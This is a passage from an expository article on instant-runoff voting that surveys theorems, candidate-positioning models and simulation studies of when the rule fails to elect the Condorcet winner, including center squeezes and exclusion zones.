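The figures for positions above 0.50 mirror these. A Condorcet winner at 0.30 cannot have a rival between 0.30 and 0.70, because that rival would be nearer the median, so the winner has a wide support interval. A candidate at 0.50 can have rivals very close on both sides, so its interval can be narrow.

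In the same model, plurality voting fails to elect the Condorcet winner exactly twice as often as IRV. The middle candidate is the Condorcet winner in half of elections. Tomlinson and colleagues' formulas imply that the middle candidate wins under plurality in 1/9 of elections, and is always the Condorcet winner in those cases. Plurality therefore fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 1/2 − 1/9 = 7/18 of elections.

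IRV also keeps winners closer to the center than plurality does. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that the variance of the winner's position is 23/540 under plurality, 1.47 times the 25/864 under IRV. A Condorcet rule would give 1/40. The standard deviations are about 0.206, 0.170 and 0.158, so IRV is much closer to the Condorcet rule than to plurality. In this model, IRV often fails to elect the Condorcet winner, but in many of those cases the candidate it elects is only a little further from the median.

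These figures depend on candidates being spread as widely as the voters and choosing their positions independently. The rate will be different if candidates tend to stand closer together.

### Plurality's head start and the five-candidate exception

Grofman and Feld proved that with single-peaked preferences, sincere voters and up to four candidates, IRV elects the Condorcet winner whenever plurality does. This holds in each individual election, whereas the three-candidate calculation compares how often the two rules fail. The theorem does not require voters to rank candidates by distance or to be distributed symmetrically.

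Grofman and Feld prove it by going through the possible orders of elimination, but a shorter argument works. Call the four candidates A, B, C and D from left to right. Suppose nobody has a majority on the first count, so the Condorcet winner is one of the inner two, say B, and suppose B leads that count. A's only neighbor is B, so A can't gain votes while B is in the race. B therefore stays ahead of A and can't be last. When A drops out, all of A's ballots pass to B. B then has the votes of everyone who prefers B to C, and they are a majority because B is the Condorcet winner.

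This argument works in any field where only one candidate stands on one side of the Condorcet winner. With five candidates, there can be two on each side, and each inner rival can collect the votes of the outer one. Grofman and Feld's example, mentioned earlier, has voters spread evenly from 0 to 100 and candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. Recomputing the shares from the midpoints gives:

| | A (9) | B (29) | C (50) | D (71) | E (91) |
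|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 19 | 20.5 | 21 | 20.5 | 19 |
| After A is out | – | 39.5 | 21 | 20.5 | 19 |
| After E is out | – | 39.5 | 21 | 39.5 | – |
| After C is out | – | 50 | – | 50 | – |

A and E tie for last in the first count, and the result is the same whichever is eliminated first. C would win under plurality with 21 percent and would beat either B or D head-to-head by 60.5 to 39.5 percent. Under IRV, C is eliminated third, and B and D tie.

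Grofman and Feld's text puts D at 71, but their diagram puts D at 79. The example works either way. With D at 79, C leads the first count with 25 percent but is eliminated third, and B beats D by 54 to 46.

Tomlinson and colleagues strengthen the comparison for symmetric electorates whose voters rank candidates by distance. With up to four candidates and no ties, the IRV winner is never further from the center than the plurality winner, even when neither is the Condorcet winner. With five or more, the IRV winner can be further out. In their simulations with random candidates, this likewise happened only with five or more candidates.

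Although IRV can do worse than plurality in a single large election, plurality offers no guarantee comparable to an exclusion zone. If voters are spread evenly and seven candidates stand at 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the candidate at 0.1 wins under plurality with 25 percent of the vote, because the other six split the rest. Five of those six are between 1/6 and 5/6, so IRV must elect one of those five.

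Tomlinson and colleagues prove that any moderate can lose under plurality, because any candidate who is not at the very end of the line can win if enough rivals enter in the right places. If voters are spread evenly along the line and many candidates take random positions on it, the plurality winner is about equally likely to come from any position.

*Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* compares the smallest exclusion zones under different voting rules. For evenly spread voters, the smallest zone is the whole line except its two endpoints under plurality, the range from 1/6 to 5/6 under IRV, and the median alone under any Condorcet rule.

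### More than one dimension

If voters also divide over a second issue, each candidate has a position on a plane, and a centrist can have opponents on more than two sides. McCune and Wilson note that a center squeeze can also happen in two dimensions. In one of their examples, the candidate nearest the center of the electorate is eliminated first, and the remaining candidate nearer the center wins. Grofman and Feld state that in two dimensions IRV can eliminate a Condorcet winner who is also the plurality winner.

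*Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* shows that the one-dimensional guarantee does not carry over to voters spread evenly over a rectangle or a higher-dimensional box. The only exclusion zone in these cases is the whole space, which always qualifies trivially because every winner comes from it. This holds for both straight-line distance and city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each issue.

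The proof uses a chain of elections that starts at the center of the box and ends at a corner. In each election, the winner of the previous one runs and loses. The center is a Condorcet position, meaning that a candidate there would beat an opponent anywhere else, while a candidate at a corner can at best tie head-to-head against an opponent at another position.

Suppose some region is an exclusion zone. It must contain the center, because otherwise a candidate at the center could beat a candidate from the region in a two-way race. It also contains the winner of the first election, since a candidate at the center ran and lost to that winner. By the same reasoning it contains the winner of the second election, and so on, until it contains the corner. But the corner can lose to any position, so the region contains every position in the box.

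For a square with sides of length 1 and straight-line distance, four elections are enough. The appendix to the extended version of *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* gives ranges of positions that work. The table uses one choice from those ranges:

| Election | First candidate out | Opponents | A possible winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5), with 16% | (0.1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9), (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1), with 21% each | (0.5, 0.1) |
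| 2 | (0.5, 0.1), with 30% | (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), with 35% each | (0, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0, 0.5), with 32% | (0, 0.18) and (0, 0.82), with 34% each | (0, 0.82) |
| 4 | (0, 0.82), with 31.7% | (0, 0), with 32.6%, and (1, 1), with 35.7% | (0, 0) |

The appendix gives the first corner in the last election as (0, 1), but the vote shares it lists are those for (0, 0). Each election ends in a tie between opponents in mirror-image positions. An exclusion zone has to hold however officials break ties, so the proof can assume that any of the tied candidates wins.

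The first election shows why a second dimension makes it harder for a centrist to survive. On the square, four opponents can eliminate a candidate at the center from almost 0.45 away, compared with 1/3 for two opponents on the line. This is because the centrist loses voters in four directions and is eliminated once its share falls below a fifth of the vote.

Longer rectangles need longer chains. For boxes with three or more dimensions, the proof places all the candidates on a flat slice parallel to two of the axes. The candidates then agree on every other issue, so only those two issues affect voters' rankings, and the election runs as it would on a rectangle. Repeating this for different pairs of axes leads to a corner of the box.

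The chain proves that no region smaller than the box has a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often Condorcet failures occur. It also doesn't show a corner candidate winning an election with a candidate at the center. In the fourth election, the corner candidate only has to outlast a candidate already at the edge of the square.

The result also doesn't cover every electorate with more than one dimension. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* constructs one that does have a smaller zone. This electorate is a long, thin strip with a large triangle of voters at one end and a small triangle at the other. The large triangle holds about 61 percent of the voters, all of whom prefer any candidate in the zone to any candidate outside it. The last candidate left in the zone therefore has a majority, so a candidate outside the zone can't win if anyone in the zone runs. The construction uses city-block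 distance. It is still unknown whether a connected electorate of this kind exists for straight-line distance.

The same work also replaces positions with friendships, so each voter is a point in a social network and prefers candidates who are fewer links away. In data on 56 New Jersey middle schools with 110 to 844 students each, it found probable approximate exclusion zones smaller than the whole network in 33 schools and ruled out any such zone in the other 23. Those zones contained 95 percent of the students on average, so the guarantee mostly excluded students on the fringe of the network.

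## Models in which candidates choose their positions

The theorems so far treat the candidates' positions as fixed. Real candidates can adjust their platforms, and potential candidates can stay out of a race they expect to lose. Published models give different results on whether IRV then draws candidates toward the median voter. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about who can enter, whether everyone votes, and how voters are spread along the line.

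### The pull toward the median

In the earlier example with evenly spread voters, L is at 0.30, C at 0.52 and R at 0.68, and R wins after C is eliminated first. L can reverse the result by moving inward to 0.33. This takes 1.5 percentage points from C, who was already last, and puts L slightly nearer than R to the median voter, so L wins the final round by 50.5 to 49.5. With only three candidates, moving inward helps a flanking candidate in both rounds, so R has the same incentive to move inward in response.

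C, the Condorcet winner, is eliminated at any position between L and R, but can win by moving away from the median voter, past R to 0.69. The first count is then L 49%, C 31.5% and R 19.5%, so R is eliminated and C beats L by 50.5% to 49.5%.

Candidates who move toward the center can all end up at the median. Suppose three or more candidates stand there and one moves slightly to the left. Under plurality, the mover wins with almost half the vote, because the others split the rest. Under IRV, the mover also leads the first count, but as the others are eliminated, their ballots transfer to those still at the median, and the last one left there wins with just over half. No candidate can gain by being the only one to move, so this is an equilibrium. Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak (2015), in *Policy Polarization and Strategic Candidacy in Elections under the Alternative Vote Rule*, state this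 result for a fixed set of candidates and contrast it with Gary Cox's proof that plurality has no such equilibrium in multicandidate races.

Merrill's 1984 simulations suggested instead that candidates who want to win would settle away from the median under plurality, runoff and Hare. But Merrill drew the candidates' positions at random, so the results are evidence about which positions do well against scattered opponents, not about whether any candidate would leave the median once all the others were there.

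The model with three randomly placed candidates and evenly spread voters illustrates how weak the pull can be. The table shows a candidate's chance of winning against two randomly placed opponents, calculated from the same inequalities as the 7/36 failure rate.

| Candidate's position | Under IRV | Under a Condorcet rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 62.7% | 64% |
| 0.45 | 65.7% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 66.7% | 100% |

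The median is still the best position under IRV, but a candidate who moves there from 0.40 gains only four percentage points, compared with 36 under a Condorcet rule. A candidate with another reason to stand at 0.40, such as conviction or party loyalty, therefore loses little by staying. In larger fields, moving toward the median can also hurt a candidate by letting a rival further out take votes, as happened to L when E stood at 0.16.

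### A moderate between two partisans

In another version of their model, Atkinson and Ganz let the moderate move, but not the two randomly drawn partisans. The moderate sees the partisans' positions and picks the winning position closest to the median voter. Voters are sincere, and ties go to the moderate.

Suppose voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with L at −0.5 and R at 0.7. A moderate at 0 gets 30 percent of first-choice votes, behind L with 37.5 and R with 32.5. If the moderate moves to 0.1, the moderate's share stays at 30 percent, but R's falls to 30 as well. The tie-break eliminates R, and the moderate beats L by 60 to 40. The moderate has to move toward the more extreme opponent because that opponent is easier to overtake. The move gives L more first-choice votes, but the moderate still wins the final round.

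If the electorate polarizes, with every voter and both partisans moving outward by 0.05, an empty gap opens around the median. The moderate then has to move to 0.25 to tie with R, at 27.5 percent each. The winning position has shifted by 0.15, three times as far as the voters. Atkinson and Ganz prove that the moderate's position must move at least as far as the voters do in a shift of this kind. Sometimes no position lets the moderate win, as in their example with partisans at −0.4 and 0.5.

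The general proof that the moderate does strictly worse requires the center to empty out, which is a stronger condition than voters being further apart. If every distance from the median grows in the same proportion, the vote shares and the moderate's chances don't change. The winning position becomes more extreme in absolute terms, but not relative to the voters.

Conclusions about IRV also depend on what it is compared with. Atkinson and Ganz argue that plurality tends to produce two-candidate races, so they compare a contest between L and R alone with an IRV contest that adds a moderate at the median. If the moderate survives the first count, the moderate wins. Otherwise the partisan nearer the median wins, as in the two-candidate race. Adding the moderate therefore never makes the outcome more extreme in this comparison, but the benefit disappears as polarization grows. Their conclusion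 that IRV is not "a meaningful buffer against extremism" is about highly polarized electorates. *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) examines empirically how far American states fit that description.

When only the right becomes more extreme, the left benefits, and the winner moves to the left on average. The moderate loses right-wing first preferences and is eliminated more often. In the last round, L then faces an R who is usually further from the median voter. In Atkinson and Ganz's example, left-wing voters follow the left half of a standard normal distribution while right-wing voters move further and further right. In the limit, the moderate gets almost no votes from the right, and L wins about 82 percent of the time and the moderate about 18 percent. L also needs fewer votes to outlast the moderate, so more extreme left-wing candidates can win.

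This result depends on each side drawing its candidate at random from its own voters. A right-wing party that kept losing this way would have a strong reason to nominate someone closer to the center, but it cannot do so in the model.

### Deciding whether to run

Dellis and colleagues instead fix the positions of potential candidates and let them decide whether to run. One group is at the median, one is to its left, and one is equally far to its right. Candidates care about policy, not about holding office, and the winner carries out the policy he or she prefers. Running has a cost, and everyone votes sincerely.

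In any equilibrium under IRV or plurality, either one candidate runs unopposed or one candidate from the left faces one from the right. A three-way race between left, median and right candidates is not an equilibrium, because at least one of the outer two would rather withdraw, save the cost of running and let the median candidate win than gamble on which side's policy prevails.

A left-right pair is stable only if a potential candidate at the median would not gain by entering. To win, that entrant would have to finish first under plurality, but under IRV would only have to avoid finishing last in the first round, because a candidate at the median wins the final round against either opponent. Entry is therefore at least as easy under IRV, and Dellis and colleagues conclude that IRV supports no more polarization than plurality does.

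IRV and plurality can give the same result. In a symmetric electorate, two outer candidates equally far from the median have equal first preferences, so a median entrant who overtakes one overtakes both. With voters spread evenly from 0 to 1, such a pair can therefore keep the median candidate from winning under either rule from anywhere between the earlier tipping points of 1/6 and 5/6.

IRV has an advantage over plurality when the electorate is lopsided, because it keeps the two candidates closer to the median. Suppose 50 percent of voters are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, 45 percent are between 0.5 and 0.75, and 5 percent are above 0.75. The entrant then takes more votes from the right-wing candidate than from the left-wing one. If running costs little, the two candidates can stand up to about 0.26 from the median under plurality, but only about 0.22 under IRV.

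In this model, the candidate whom a majority would prefer to each rival expects to be squeezed out and does not run, so the ballots would show no Condorcet failure. If centrists in real elections also consider the voting rule when deciding whether to run, a low failure rate is weaker evidence against the squeeze than it seems.

Allowing candidates to enter also doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs. A median candidate running unopposed is always an equilibrium in this model. *Politics Transformed?* (Buisseret and Prato 2022) reports a similar finding from Steven Callander's 2005 model of candidates who want office. Under IRV, that model has both equilibria with every candidate at the median and polarized equilibria, though the threat of a centrist entrant limits the polarization. Dellis and colleagues could extend their own result to four positions, but to five only under extra conditions,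 because in counts with more rounds an additional candidate may either help or hurt neighboring candidates.

### Concentrated factions

A skewed electorate can also pull the winner away from the median. In *Why Party Leaders Are More Extreme than Their Members*, McGann, Grofman and Koetzle (2002) studied how the parties in the US House of Representatives choose their leaders. Members vote repeatedly, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out after each ballot. If members vote sincerely and their preferences don't change between ballots, this gives the same result as IRV.

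McGann and colleagues placed members on a scale from 0 to 100 using interest groups' ratings of their voting records. A liberal group rated Democrats and a conservative group rated Republicans, so higher scores are more extreme in both parties. Members of both parties clustered at the more extreme end, with a long tail of moderates. Each simulation ran 1,000 elections with ten candidates placed at random, and the ranges below come from four assumptions about where candidates tend to stand.

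| | House Democrats | House Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Median member | 70 | 78 |
| Median simulated winner | 75–77 | 80–83 |
| Median actual leader | 76 | 80 |
| Elections won by the Condorcet winner | 27–59% | 30–55% |

Both the simulated winners and the actual leaders fall between the median and the part of the scale where members are most concentrated. This match is some evidence for the model, but members may choose leaders for reasons other than their positions, such as seniority or skill at raising money.

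McGann and colleagues also tried a model in which factions choose the candidates. Each member joins the faction whose median member is closest, and each faction nominates its median member. With four Democratic factions, the nominees stand at about 18, 47, 71 and 88. The nominee at 71 is almost exactly at the party's median, but the one at 88 wins. With two to nine factions, the winner was more liberal than the median Democrat in every case but one. A concentrated wing of the party can therefore beat a larger but more scattered group.

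McGann and colleagues saw no reason to expect a stable set of positions under this kind of election, since a faction can often do better by nominating someone else. The argument for all candidates standing at the median doesn't depend on the shape of the electorate, so skewness alone can't explain the difference. The two results differ because of how freely candidates can move. Office-seekers who can stand anywhere have no reason to leave the median once they are all there, but a faction that always nominates its own median member never gets there.

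### When voters can stay home

In all of these models every voter casts a complete ballot, so a candidate gains nothing by exciting loyal supporters. Buisseret and Prato drop this assumption. In their model, a majority of the electorate consists of candidate A's base, candidate B's base and a group of moderates between them. A and B compete for these voters, and A has the larger base. A third candidate, C, has the support of a separate minority and makes no strategic choices. A and B each choose whether to appeal to their base or to the moderates, and then a random shock determines which of them the moderates prefer. People vote only if they like a candidate enough, and they rank a second candidate only if they like that one enough too.

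Under plurality, A needs the moderates' votes to beat C on first preferences alone, so A appeals to them whenever they outnumber A's base. Under IRV, A first has to outlast B and can then collect second preferences from B's voters. A therefore appeals to the base instead if the base's turnout alone would exceed the combined turnout of the moderates and B's base.

Suppose A's base has 44 people, B's has 10, and there are 46 moderates, half of whom vote. C's supporters cast 40 votes. A base turns out at 70 percent for a candidate who appeals to it and at 60 percent for one who appeals to the moderates, as B does. If A appeals to the base, A gets 30.8 votes, while B gets only 29 even if every moderate who votes prefers B. B is eliminated, and A beats C if a third of B's ballots rank A next. If A had appealed to the moderates and won none of them, A would have had 26.4 votes and been eliminated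 before B. Under plurality, A would have lost to C by 30.8 votes to 40.

IRV can push A, the stronger of the two candidates, away from the center. Buisseret and Prato find that this is more likely when partisan loyalties are strong, turnout is low and B's base is small. When B's base is larger, IRV gives A more reason to moderate than plurality does. B's incentive to moderate is never weaker under IRV than under plurality.

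A later version, *Electoral Competition, Turnout, and Ranked Choice Voting* (2023), keeps the finding about appeals to the base and adds that IRV may make a candidate who would lose every pairwise contest more likely to win. This can't happen if everyone votes and ranks all the candidates, because the winner must beat the other finalist in the last round. It becomes possible if the pairwise contests would draw different voters, or if they count the preferences of people who abstained or ranked only one candidate in the IRV election.

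Atsusaka and Landsman (2025), in *When Does Ranked-Choice Voting Reduce Polarization?*, simulate elections in ethnically divided societies in which candidates keep adjusting their positions to increase their vote share. They find that IRV may reduce ideological polarization among candidates more than plurality does, across different electoral contexts and voter distributions. Buisseret and Prato's opposite result depends on turnout responding to platforms. If the same share of each group voted whatever the candidates promised, A would gain no votes by appealing to a base that already preferred A, and would have a clear incentive to compete for the moderates.

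## Simulations with invented electorates

Researchers who run simulations usually don't model how candidates choose their positions. They simulate thousands of elections, placing voters and candidates at random each time, to see how often each voting rule elects the Condorcet winner.

*Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory* (Chamberlin and Cohen, 1978) compares four voting rules using simulated electorates. In such simulations, a computer draws each voter's position from a chosen distribution, usually a bell curve on each issue. It draws the candidates' positions from a curve that may be narrower or wider than the voters'. It then ranks the candidates for each voter from nearest to farthest, counts the ballots under each rule, and compares the winners with the Condorcet winner.

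These simulations usually measure a voting rule's Condorcet efficiency, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule elects that candidate. An efficiency of 80 percent means the rule fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 20 percent of the elections that have one.

Published failure rates range from 3 percent to 68 percent because researchers make different assumptions about the electorate and the candidates. Chance contributes little to this variation in the larger simulations. With 100,000 elections, the standard error on a failure rate of 15 percent is about a tenth of a percentage point.

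### Random rankings as a baseline

In the simplest invented electorate, each voter picks a ranking at random, with every possible ranking equally likely, so there is no left or right. Social choice theorists call this model "impartial culture", and Merrill called it a random society.

*Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections* (Vandercruyssen, 1999) reprints Merrill's 1984 results for 25 voters and adds a run of 10,000 elections for each number of candidates. The table gives Condorcet efficiencies.

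| Candidates | IRV, Merrill | IRV, Vandercruyssen | Plurality, Merrill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.2% | 93.8% | 79.1% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 89.5% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 89.1% | 85.1% | 62.1% |
| 7 | 84.8% | 78.5% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 77.9% | 72.8% | 42.6% |

The two IRV columns probably differ because of ties, which are common with 25 voters. Vandercruyssen's program eliminates all candidates tied for last place at once, and the Condorcet winner may be among them. With 225 voters, Vandercruyssen's figure for five candidates rises to 88.3 percent, close to Merrill's. An open-source program, *Election Simulator 3000*, also reproduces Merrill's random-society results.

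IRV does well when voters' preferences are random because no candidate is the natural second choice of two opposing camps. The Condorcet winner wins its pairwise contests by luck, and the same luck tends to give it extra first preferences. IRV's Condorcet efficiency still falls as candidates are added, since each extra round is another chance for the Condorcet winner to come last.

Vandercruyssen also drew rankings at random from only the single-peaked ones. IRV then elected the Condorcet winner in 77.6 percent of elections with five candidates and 83.4 percent with six. The failures were mostly an effect of having 25 voters rather than a center squeeze. Five candidates in a fixed left-right order allow 16 single-peaked rankings. From left to right, the candidates come first in 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 of them.

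In a very large electorate, the middle candidate would therefore start with 37.5 percent of the vote. After the two end candidates dropped out, the middle candidate would still have 37.5 percent, against 31.25 percent for each neighbor, and would win. With 25 voters, the middle candidate gets about nine votes and each neighbor about eight, and chance often reverses that lead. With six candidates, the two in the middle have equal expected support and usually meet in the last round, where the Condorcet winner wins.

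### Four candidates, bunched or spread out

Chamberlin and Cohen gave voters and candidates positions on four issues and varied how widely the candidates were spread compared with the voters. A relative dispersion of 1.0 means candidates are as spread out as voters. The detailed figures here come from the reprint in Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems*, which argues for its own Condorcet rule.

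| Relative dispersion of the four candidates | IRV, 21 voters | IRV, 1,000 voters | Plurality, 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.4) | 72% | 32% | 27% |
| Medium (1.0) | 75% | 60% | 33% |
| High (1.5) | 90% | 84% | 70% |
| Random rankings | 92% | 92% | 69% |

With 1,000 voters and bunched candidates, IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in about two elections out of three, compared with one in twelve when rankings were random.

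When candidates are bunched, the size of the electorate greatly affects how often instant-runoff eliminates the Condorcet winner. A sample of 21 voters is unevenly spread, so the Condorcet winner may be the candidate who happens to have several voters close by, and those voters also rank that candidate first. With 1,000 voters, the sample closely follows the bell curve, and the Condorcet winner is usually the most central candidate, who is most exposed to losing first preferences to rivals on both sides. Results from committee-sized electorates therefore understate how often public elections would eliminate the Condorcet winner.

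Chamberlin and Cohen also recorded how close each winner was to the center of the electorate. With low dispersion and 1,000 voters, the results were:

| Rule | Nearest candidate wins | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 87% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| IRV | 33% | 33% | 29% | 5% |
| Plurality | 23% | 27% | 12% | 38% |

IRV rarely elected the candidate farthest from the center, whom plurality elected most often, but it elected the other three almost equally often. It elected the most central candidate 33 percent of the time, only a small improvement on the 25 percent expected from a random draw. All four candidates stood fairly close to the center in these elections, though, so even the third-nearest was not an extremist relative to the voters.

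### Why bunching lowers the score

If every candidate on a line moves halfway to the median voter, the midpoints between candidates also move halfway. The Condorcet winner stays the same, but if that candidate has rivals on both sides, the interval of voters who rank the candidate first becomes half as wide and contains fewer voters.

The size of the effect can be calculated for three candidates. Let voters follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and draw the candidates from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Integrating numerically over all candidate positions that produce a center squeeze gives:

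| Relative dispersion | Condorcet failures under IRV |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.5% |
| 1.0 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 43% |

The middle figure is a little below the exact 7/36, or 19.4 percent, for voters and candidates spread evenly between two endpoints.

With three candidates in a symmetric electorate, the rate at which instant-runoff eliminates Condorcet winners can't go above 50 percent, however tightly the candidates bunch, because half of Condorcet winners have both rivals on the same side and so can't be eliminated. This protection is less common with more candidates, since all the rivals are on one side in only a quarter of elections with four candidates and an eighth with five.

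### Merrill's five candidates

Merrill ran similar simulations with five candidates, and varied the number of issues and the correlation between them as well as the dispersion. A correlation of 0.5 means that a voter's position on one issue partly predicts the same voter's position on another. Accurate Democracy reprints these Condorcet efficiencies from Merrill's 1988 book:

| Issues | IRV, dispersion 1.0 | IRV, dispersion 0.5 | Plurality, dispersion 1.0 | Plurality, dispersion 0.5 |
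|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, correlated | 78% | 34% | 57% | 21% |
| Two, independent | 83% | 38% | 61% | 27% |
| Four, correlated | 86% | 50% | 67% | 28% |
| Four, independent | 97% | 72% | 81% | 42% |

The same reprint gives 88 percent for IRV with random rankings, close to the 89.1 percent in the 1984 table that Vandercruyssen copied.

Halving the dispersion lowered IRV's score by 25 to 45 percentage points. Increasing the number of issues from two to four raised its score in every case. This increase is compatible with the exclusion-zone theorem for two or more dimensions, because the theorem concerns the worst arrangement of candidates rather than the average one.

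More issues help a centrist because candidates who differ on many issues are further apart. If candidates have a standard deviation of 1 on each issue, a typical rival is about √2 from the center with two issues and about 2 with four. The spread of voters in the direction of any one rival stays the same, so each rival takes fewer of the centrist's votes.

For example, suppose a candidate stands at the exact center of a normal electorate and has four rivals at these typical distances. The rivals stand on both sides of the center along each axis if there are two issues, and one on each axis if there are four.

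| Issues | Dispersion | Centrist's first preferences | Each rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.0 | 27% | 18% |
| Two | 0.5 | 8% | 23% |
| Four | 1.0 | 50% | 12% |
| Four | 0.5 | 23% | 19% |

The centrist is the Condorcet winner in all four elections, but comes last only when there are two issues and the rivals are close. Merrill's scores are also lowest with two issues and low dispersion. Correlation between issues lowers the score because it makes voters and candidates differ mostly along one combined dimension, so four correlated issues act like fewer than four.

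Merrill also measured how much the failures reduced voters' total utility, on a scale where a randomly picked candidate scores 0 and the candidate with the highest total utility scores 100. Utility depends on how close the winner is to the voters. At dispersion 1.0, IRV scored between 88 and 98. At 0.5, it scored between 40 and 82, while plurality scored between −1 and 52. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one scored at least 96 throughout. In 1984, Merrill described IRV's results as mixed but generally intermediate.

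A later set of spatial simulations ranked IRV lower. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) compared rules trial by trial and found that plurality, the two-round runoff, IRV and approval voting performed worst. Minimax, a Condorcet rule that elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, did better than plurality in 68,271 trials and worse in 2,118.

### Uncertain voters and polarized ones

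In 1985 Merrill fitted a logistic regression to simulated elections to predict a rule's Condorcet efficiency from the number of candidates, the number of issues, the correlation between issues and the relative dispersion. Merrill then changed the electorate in ways the regression did not include and compared the new results with its predictions. For many rules, efficiency rose when voters were unsure where the candidates stood, and it was low in a polarized society. Accurate Democracy reports both effects for IRV. Approval voting and the Coombs rule, which eliminates the candidate with the most last places, were the least sensitive to the assumptions.

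One likely reason IRV does better when voters know less is that mistakes about candidates' positions make rankings more random, and IRV does better with random rankings than with bunched candidates. A centrist also gains first preferences if some voters wrongly place the centrist's rivals further away than they are. The higher score doesn't mean that voters get a better winner, because the Condorcet winner is now determined from mistaken rankings.

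### Two peaks instead of one

McCune and Wilson simulated polarized electorates in detail in their 2025 and 2026 papers. For the 2026 paper, they ran 100,000 elections under each model, with three candidates and 4,001 voters in each election. They used a standard normal electorate and the two-cluster electorates described earlier, varying the width of the clusters and splitting voters between them either evenly or 60–40. Candidates come from the same distribution as voters, so relative dispersion is always 1.0 and a more polarized electorate also has more polarized candidates.

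Neither paper gives a Condorcet failure rate for these models. The 2026 paper counts how often IRV elects a "weakest" candidate, under several definitions. The most useful definition here is the Borda loser, the candidate with the lowest Borda score. A candidate scores two points for each first-place ranking and one for each second-place ranking.

On a line with complete ballots, IRV elects a Borda loser only after a center squeeze, because a Condorcet winner can never be the Borda loser. Most squeezes don't elect one, though. To be the Borda loser, the eventual winner must start behind the other finalist by more than half of its net gain from the centrist's transfers. In Nanson's twelve-voter election, Right started one vote behind Left and gained three, so it won after the squeeze without being the Borda loser. The Borda scores were 15 for Center, 11 for Right and 10 for Left.

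The other definitions are less helpful for this purpose. McCune and Wilson prove that when preferences are single-peaked and ballots are complete, the IRV winner never has the most last-place rankings. The rate of such winners is therefore zero on a line, even though squeezes are common. Electing the candidate with the lowest social utility is not always a Condorcet failure either, because that candidate can be the Condorcet winner.

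The 2025 paper is about reinforcement paradoxes, in which officials could split the ballots into two piles that both elect the same candidate, although the full set elects someone else. McCune and Wilson estimated how often the candidate with the fewest first preferences could win both piles. On a line, that candidate must be a squeezed centrist, C. In one pile, C must have more first preferences than L, and R must have fewer than L and C combined, so R has less than twice C's number. The same limits apply in the other pile with L and R swapped. Across both piles, L and R together therefore have less than three times C's first preferences, so C must have more than a quarter of the total.

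If a squeezed centrist has more than a quarter of first preferences, the ballots can also be divided into two piles so that the centrist wins both. The paradox rate is therefore the rate of squeezes in which the centrist has between a quarter and a third of first preferences. The clusters in the 2025 paper are at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1, which is equivalent to clusters at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two papers' results can be compared directly. The last column again comes from integrating over the candidates' positions.

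| Electorate on a line | IRV elects the Borda loser | Squeezed centrist has over a quarter | All squeezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 1.7% | 4.5% | 15% |
| Two equal clusters | 8.9% | 4.2% | about 27% |
| Two clusters, 60–40 | 1.7% | 6.5% | at least 6.5% |

The same integration gives 4.5 and 4.1 percent for the middle column's first two entries, in line with the simulations.

The Borda-loser rate includes about one in eight center squeezes in the one-peaked electorate and one in three in the electorate with equal clusters. It also falls when the clusters become unequal, while the rate in the next column rises. Neither rate is a reliable guide to the total frequency of center squeezes. McCune and Wilson's conclusion that IRV rarely elects a weak candidate is compatible with a center squeeze in more than a quarter of elections.

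In the two-cluster model, the squeeze usually involves two candidates in one cluster and one in the other, because few candidates stand between the clusters. If the inner candidate of the pair is nearest the median voter, that candidate is the Condorcet winner but has to split that cluster's votes with a more extreme ally. The candidate on the other side gets almost all of the other cluster's votes, so the Condorcet winner is eliminated first if the ally takes the larger part of their shared cluster.

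With a second issue, the Borda-loser rate fell to 0.3 percent in the one-peaked electorate. But it rose to 12.1 percent when both issues had two equal clusters, which puts voters around the four corners of a square. McCune and Wilson report that a Condorcet winner exists in more than 99 percent of their simulated elections, so at least 11 percent of elections in this model must be Condorcet failures. Whether adding an issue improves IRV's performance therefore depends on whether the new issue also polarizes voters.

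### What bullet votes do to the measured rate

McCune and Wilson also repeated their simulations with about 35 percent of voters ranking only one candidate. Candidates left off a ballot shared its remaining Borda points. In the electorate with two equal clusters on a line, the rate at which IRV elected the Borda loser fell from 8.9 percent to 2.3 percent. McCune and Wilson offer only a tentative explanation, based on the candidates' positions.

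Another likely reason is that bullet votes shrink a centrist's head-to-head wins, as in the earlier worked example. If L and R are evenly matched, *z* is C's share of first preferences and 65 percent of R's supporters rank C second, C beats L only if

*z* + 0.65(1 − *z*)/2 > (1 − *z*)/2,

which requires *z* to be above about 15 percent. A centrist with a smaller share is no longer the Condorcet winner on the ballots cast, even though most voters still prefer that candidate to either rival. The IRV count eliminates the same centrist as before, but the election no longer counts as a Condorcet failure. By the same arithmetic, a centrist below 15 percent also becomes the Borda loser, so the IRV winner can't be.

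Truncated ballots, which leave some candidates unranked, hide the most severe center squeezes, in which the centrist has very few first preferences. If instant-runoff voting rarely appears to eliminate a Condorcet winner on such ballots, missing rankings may be part of the reason.

In the same model, bullet votes, which rank only one candidate, raised the share of elections won by the candidate with the lowest social utility from 0.7 percent to 9.8 percent. With two equal clusters on each of two issues, the share reached 21.2 percent, the highest in McCune and Wilson's main results. They found that when voters cast partial ballots, a Condorcet rule elected such candidates about as often as IRV did, so these wins come mainly from the missing rankings and only a little from IRV.

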